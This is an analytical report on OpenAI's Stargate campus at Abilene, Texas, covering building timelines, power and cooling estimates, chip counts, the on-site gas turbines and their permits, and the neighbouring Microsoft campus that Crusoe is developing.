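The evidence doesn't support dates this exact. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operational. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was running at Abilene, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI has since moved its start date for Buildings 3 and 4 to late May, assuming they started a month after Oracle's statement. September 10 is the day Oracle reported on Buildings 5 and 6, so they may have started earlier.

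That report is the strongest evidence for phase two. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, as saying that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW and 75% of the capacity, "have now been delivered to the customer". The customer is OpenAI, so Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips were installed and ready. Magouyrk added that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Abilene, so a large part of the campus must have been working for some time.

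The only estimate of when Buildings 7 and 8 will be operational is an extrapolation from Building 3. In an image from March 24, 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had in late September 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Building 3 became operational seven months after that, in April, and added seven months to March 24 to reach early November. But its timeline now puts Building 3 in late May, nearly eight months after the September image, which would move the estimate to about November 18. Both dates fall before December, but they depend on the last buildings progressing at least as fast as Building 3 did. Epoch AI's latest image, from late July, showed roofs on all of the last four buildings and work continuing inside.

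### From 824 MW to 1.2 GW

The eight buildings each have 103 MW of IT power, for a total of 824 MW, about 376 MW less than the campus's 1.2 GW site capacity.

Most of the gap is cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI compared six sources that put the total power of an Abilene building between 139 and 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. That figure includes 44 MW of overhead per building, or 352 MW for all eight. Together, the eight buildings come to 1,176 MW. The remaining 24 MW may be reserve or may come from rounding up to 1.2 GW.

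An Abilene building therefore needs about 1.43 watts at peak for every watt that reaches the computers. Epoch AI normally assumes 1.2 for the big cloud companies' own data centers. At that ratio the campus would need about 990 MW. Part of the difference is the extra power needed to cool the buildings in a hot place with very little water.

### Cooling and water

Fans can't easily carry away the heat of chips packed this densely, so the campus uses direct-to-chip liquid cooling. Liquid runs through metal plates that sit on the chips and absorbs their heat. Rows of chillers outside the buildings, each with 24 fans, release the heat into the air, and the cooled liquid returns to the chips.

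Many data centers instead use cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. Towers use less electricity but need a steady supply of water. Abilene's loop is closed, so it needs 8 million gallons for the initial fill and little afterwards. Oracle expects each building to use 12,625 gallons a year for maintenance and water quality, or 101,000 gallons for all eight, about as much as one American household uses in a year.

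Oracle's figure covers only the cooling system, not taps, toilets or the water builders use to flush new pipes. Southland Brandt designed a filtering system that it expected to cut the water used to flush the chilled-water pipes by 75%, but ENR doesn't give the amount in gallons.

Tom's Hardware reported that bad weather in the first winter disrupted the liquid cooling equipment and took several buildings offline for days. Cleanview also mentions trouble with power equipment. Only two buildings were fully operational that winter, so "several" probably means those two, perhaps with others that were still starting up. Little or none of the campus may have been working during the outage, even though both buildings counted as operational.

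### How many chips?

Crusoe announced in March 2025 that each building could run up to "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s", and ENR repeated the phrase. Taken literally, this is impossible, because an NVL72 is a whole rack of 72 GPUs and a building has room for only 2,000 racks. 50,000 racks would hold 3.6 million GPUs, and a building's 103 MW would give each GPU 29 watts, far too little to run it.

If Crusoe meant 50,000 GPUs, each gets about 2,060 watts, which is reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that a data center needs 1.74 watts of IT power for each watt its AI chips use, because the servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking. Dividing by 1.74 leaves about 1,180 watts for the GPU itself, close to the 1,200 or so that this type can draw. Fifty thousand GPUs would fill 694 racks, about a third of the available places. The other places presumably hold networking and storage equipment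 or stay empty, since a building would use up its power long before its floor space.

Crusoe's first announcement, in July 2024, gave a limit of 100,000 GPUs per building. That would leave about 1,000 watts per GPU, too little for these chips at full load. Crusoe may have meant an earlier chip that uses less power, or it may have given the total for both buildings of phase one.

Oracle's deliveries support the figure of 50,000 per building. By its December 2025 call, it had delivered more than 96,000 GB200s to Abilene, nearly enough for two buildings. From June to August 2026 it delivered 131,000 GPUs, which Magouyrk said was 1.9 times the previous quarter's number. That implies about 69,000 in the previous quarter and about 200,000 across the two, enough for four more buildings. These figures omit deliveries between December and February, but Oracle needed only about 4,000 more GPUs to fill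 the first two buildings.

The same numbers cast some doubt on Epoch AI's date for Buildings 3 and 4. By the end of May 2026, Oracle had delivered roughly 169,000 GPUs, enough for about three and a half buildings. Unless it delivered many more over the winter, it was probably still filling the fourth building in June.

Together, the eight buildings would hold 400,000 GPUs, with about as much computing power as a million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The Financial Times also reported 400,000 chips in Oracle's $40 billion order. The newspaper was probably not counting "superchips" of two GPUs each, because the campus could not power 800,000 GPUs.

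## Where does its power come from, and what is being added beside it?

The Abilene campus gets most of its electricity from the Texas grid. It also has a 360 MW gas plant, which Crusoe describes as backup, although the permits let it run all year. At full load the eight buildings need about 1,176 MW, so even with the gas plant at full output, more than 800 MW has to come from the grid. Next door, Crusoe is developing the Microsoft campus, which will have a 900 MW power plant.

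### From the grid to the buildings

Lancium's connection to the Texas grid can carry 1.2 GW, just enough for all eight buildings. The power passes through two substations, one of 200 MW and one of 1 GW. Lancium built the smaller one in 2022 and expanded it in 2024, according to Epoch AI. The larger one looked nearly finished in a satellite image from January 2026 and complete in late July.

So the campus had only the smaller substation for the first months. Epoch AI considers it large enough for Buildings 1 and 2, but Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building means the two would need 294 MW at peak. Either the expanded substation can carry more than 200 MW, the chips were drawing well below their maximum, or the gas plant made up the difference. Four buildings would need 588 MW, slightly more than the first substation and the gas plant could supply together, so the second substation was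 probably in use by the time Buildings 3 and 4 reached full load.

### Why a large user came here

Crusoe said in March 2025 that the availability of low-carbon energy "factored heavily into site selection". A large customer beside the wind farms can use some of the power that the transmission lines can't carry. But the campus draws on the same mix of power as everyone else on the grid, and on a calm night much of that mix comes from gas.

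The grid connection probably mattered at least as much as the wind. When Crusoe started work in June 2024, Lancium's first substation was already two years old. Long waits for grid connections are a serious obstacle for AI data centers, and Epoch AI reports that at least three of the seven US Stargate sites are using on-site gas plants to avoid them. Of the seven, it lists both on-site gas and the grid only for Abilene.

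An AI company loses far more than a bitcoin miner does by switching off during a grid shortage. If the campus starts its on-site gas plant instead, it can draw up to 360 MW less from the grid while its computers keep working. Michael McNamara, Lancium's chief executive, said that combining on-site power with a grid connection would turn large users "from potential risks to robust grid assets".

### The gas plant on paper

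The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator, knows the campus as the Longhorn Data Center. The fullest description of its gas plant comes from Meszaros (2025), in *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, a set of permit papers from a consultant working for Crusoe. The papers include a January 2025 application that lists ten turbines:

| Turbine | Number | Power each | Total |
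|---|---|---|---|
| Titan 350 | 5 | 38 MW | 190 MW |
| GE LM2500 | 5 | 34.1 MW | 170.5 MW |
| Both types | 10 | | 360.5 MW |

*Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives a figure of 350 MW, which is probably this total rounded down. The site drawing calls the Titans "Solar" generators after their manufacturer, Solar Turbines, but all ten burn natural gas.

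The turbines are simple-cycle, so they release their hot exhaust instead of using it to make steam and more electricity. This wastes fuel but lets a plant start quickly, which suits backup. In the drawing, the five GE turbines feed Building 1 and the five Titans feed Building 2. Each group can produce more than the 147 MW that one building needs at peak. The plant was evidently meant as a complete second supply for the first two buildings, but it could not fully supply eight.

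The campus also has diesel generators for emergencies. The January 2025 application listed 18, and a later draft of TCEQ's *Federal Operating Permit* for the site lists 62, with a combined capacity of about 170 MW. The turbines and diesels together could supply about 530 MW, less than half of what the eight buildings need. On those figures, a long grid failure would shut down much of the campus.

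### Backup or everyday power?

Crusoe and Oracle describe the gas plant as backup power. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said during a 2025 visit to Abilene, "We're burning gas to run this data center." He added that he hoped Stargate would rely on many other power sources in the long run.

The permits allow either use. The January 2025 application lists 8,760 expected operating hours a year for each turbine, which is continuous operation, and no more than 300 for each diesel generator. Applicants often request more hours than they plan to use because exceeding a permit is costly, so Crusoe may run the turbines less than the application suggests. According to TCEQ's draft permit, none of the turbines' electricity is sold to a utility, and the campus uses all of it.

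Several pieces of evidence suggest that the turbines have done more than stand by:

- In late September 2025, around the time the first building became fully operational, Epoch AI saw five turbines in place and five under construction. Five could have powered the whole building, so Altman's remark may have been literally true.
- In late March 2026, thermal images showed one of the ten turbines running, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*, an investigation by an environmental news outlet.
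- In April 2026, Epoch AI described the campus's power supply as a mix of on-site gas and grid electricity.

One turbine running on one occasion could have been a test. Even so, the most likely account comes from *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by Cleanview, the firm that measured how fast Crusoe built. *Stargate Abilene* suggests that the turbines may have been a main power source at first and would become backup once the full grid connection was working. Cleanview found that Crusoe finished the gas plant in January 2026, after 13 months of work. The second substation was nearly ready by then, so the campus may have needed gas every day for only a short time. Nobody seems to have published the turbines' running hours, which would show whether this account is right.

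A newer application fits the backup explanation better. It is for TCEQ permission to burn diesel in the five GE turbines for up to 200 hours a year each, according to TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* for permit 182267. Diesel costs more than pipeline gas, but the campus can store it, which would keep those turbines running if the gas supply and the grid both failed.

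### Emissions, and an argument about permits

According to Floodlight, the existing turbines and diesel generators could release over 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, along with 1,000 tons of other harmful pollutants. The greenhouse gas figure is based on the turbines running almost constantly. At full power all year, they would produce about 3.2 million megawatt-hours and emit roughly half a ton of greenhouse gases per megawatt-hour, which is normal for this kind of turbine. If they ran 5% of the time, they would emit about 80,000 tons a year.

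Critics object to the developers' use of two kinds of minor air permit, which require neither environmental reviews nor a chance for the public to comment. A major source of pollution normally needs a major permit, which requires both. Regulators commonly use one of the minor permits for small businesses such as dry cleaners. Omaira Garcia, whose house is about 500 yards from the gas plant, told Floodlight that she learned of the data center only after construction had begun.

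The developers have since applied for a major permit for 41 more turbines and 18 more diesel generators. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that "all of this should have been rolled into one permit". Under EPA policy, regulators are to judge a project as a whole, and the agency uses the term "sham permits" in its handbooks for minor permits that come before a major one. TCEQ replied that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules.

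The strength of Buckheit's case depends on what the developers were planning when they applied for the first ten turbines. They had already announced a 1.2 GW campus, so they knew it would grow well beyond two buildings. But they expected the grid to power that campus, a plan that would not obviously include 41 more turbines. If the new turbines are for the Microsoft campus, Crusoe could argue that they belong to a separate project for a different customer. However, the application covers the same registered site, the Longhorn Data Center.

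That application is probably the one described in TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* for permit 182126. Crusoe itself is the applicant, and the summary describes more generating equipment for data center buildings. The proposed yearly emissions include 870 tons of carbon monoxide, 313 tons of fine particles and 760 tons of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. The main pollutants total about 3,100 tons a year, roughly three times what Floodlight reported for the existing equipment.

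### The solar panels and batteries

The March 2025 announcement said Lancium's plan for the site included "large-scale behind-the-meter battery storage and solar resources", but gave no sizes or dates. The drawing of the gas plant, last revised in December 2024, has a space for a battery unit marked "future".

There is little sign that Lancium or Crusoe has built solar panels or batteries. Epoch AI's notes on satellite images up to July 2026 describe substations, turbines and chillers, but neither panels nor batteries. Cleanview lists only gas turbines as generating equipment. Neither source was looking specifically for solar or storage, and a small battery would be easy to miss from above. A solar farm large enough to supply significant power would be hard to miss, because solar farms typically need five to ten acres per MW. Even 1,000 acres of panels would produce at most 200 MW, and only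 in strong sunshine.

Batteries would be more practical, because they take up little land and can respond in a fraction of a second when the load changes. Crusoe plans to install them at the Microsoft campus.

### The expansion OpenAI dropped

Before Microsoft became involved, OpenAI planned to expand at Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI dropped the plan in March 2026. Sachin Katti, who runs its computing infrastructure, wrote on X that the company had considered expanding further but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". He said OpenAI had more than half a dozen sites under development, including one with Oracle in Wisconsin.

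Katti described the decision but gave no reason for it. Bloomberg reported that talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, which is a possible reason. The two accounts are compatible, since a company with several other sites can easily walk away from slow negotiations at one of them. They differ mainly in emphasis. Katti made the decision sound like a free choice among good options, while Bloomberg's report suggests that the Abilene deal had become difficult.

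On March 27, Crusoe announced the 900 MW Microsoft campus. Its capacity equals the difference between 1.2 GW and 2.1 GW, so Microsoft seems to have taken over much the same expansion. O'Brien also described it as a project that OpenAI had declined. Crusoe was already clearing the land on the day of the announcement, so the site can't have stood idle for long. The deal puts Microsoft next to OpenAI at a time when the two companies are less close than they were. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider and still owns about 27% of it.

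### The Microsoft campus

Each of the two buildings on the Microsoft campus will have more than three times the IT power of a building at the Abilene campus. Crusoe says the design will suit the next generation of AI chips, which use more power per rack. Cooling will again use a closed loop. Crusoe expects to energize the first building in mid-2027 and has not given a date for the second.

| | Abilene campus | Microsoft campus | Both |
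|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| IT power per building | 103 MW | 336 MW | |
| Total IT power | 824 MW | 672 MW | 1,496 MW |
| Site capacity | 1,200 MW | 900 MW | 2,100 MW |
| On-site power plant | 360 MW | 900 MW (planned) | 1,260 MW |

Crusoe's figure of 2.1 GW for the two projects is therefore correct as site capacity. O'Brien called it "computing capacity", but the computers will have about 1.5 GW available, so that description overstates their power by about 40%.

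The largest difference between the two projects is how they get their electricity. At the Abilene campus, the gas plant can supply less than a third of the peak load. The Microsoft campus will have a plant as large as its whole site capacity, so it could in principle run without the grid. The eight existing buildings need nearly all of Lancium's 1.2 GW connection, which leaves almost nothing for the Microsoft campus. Unless Lancium has arranged a larger connection, Microsoft's plant will have to run every day. Crusoe describes the plant as "dedicated energy" but also says it will support the grid's resilience, which implies a grid connection.

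Crusoe's announcement didn't name the plant's fuel. Natural gas is by far the most likely, given the pending application for 41 turbines. Crusoe has also ordered 29 GE turbines since December 2024, totaling nearly 1 GW, and only five are at the existing plant. Cleanview guessed that most or all of the 29 were for OpenAI's campus, but it assumed that on-site gas would match the campus's full 1.2 GW. Some may now be going to Microsoft's plant or to another Crusoe project.

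If Baxtel's directory is right, the campus stands on land that Lancium bought in 2025. Crusoe didn't name an investor or a lender in its announcement, and nothing in it suggests that the joint venture with Blue Owl's funds and Primary is involved. Crusoe promised thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones. The last confirmed work appears to be the land clearing in March 2026.

### The Texas permit freeze

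In September 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told TCEQ to pause all permits for data center projects. The agency issued no permits for gas plants at data centers for almost two months, according to Thomas (2026) in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, a Cleanview newsletter. In November, Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a longer pause that would last until the state has stricter rules.

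Approvals resumed in mid-November, while Abbott was still in office. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, complained in *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) that TCEQ had restarted without telling the public. Within a week the agency had approved about 5 GW of on-site gas plants. As Thomas explained in a second newsletter that week, the largest will power a different OpenAI site, the Stargate campus that another developer, Vantage, is building in neighboring Shackelford County.

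The freeze applied to new approvals, so it should not have affected the ten turbines already at Abilene, whose main state permit dates from January 22, 2025. The application for 41 more turbines is at greater risk. In July, Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee now at Public Citizen, called its approval "a foregone conclusion", but that was before the freeze and the election. It isn't clear whether TCEQ has acted on the application since. Abbott remains governor until January 19, 2027. If the turbines are for the Microsoft campus and have no permit by then, Hinojosa's pause could leave the first building without its power plant in mid-2027.
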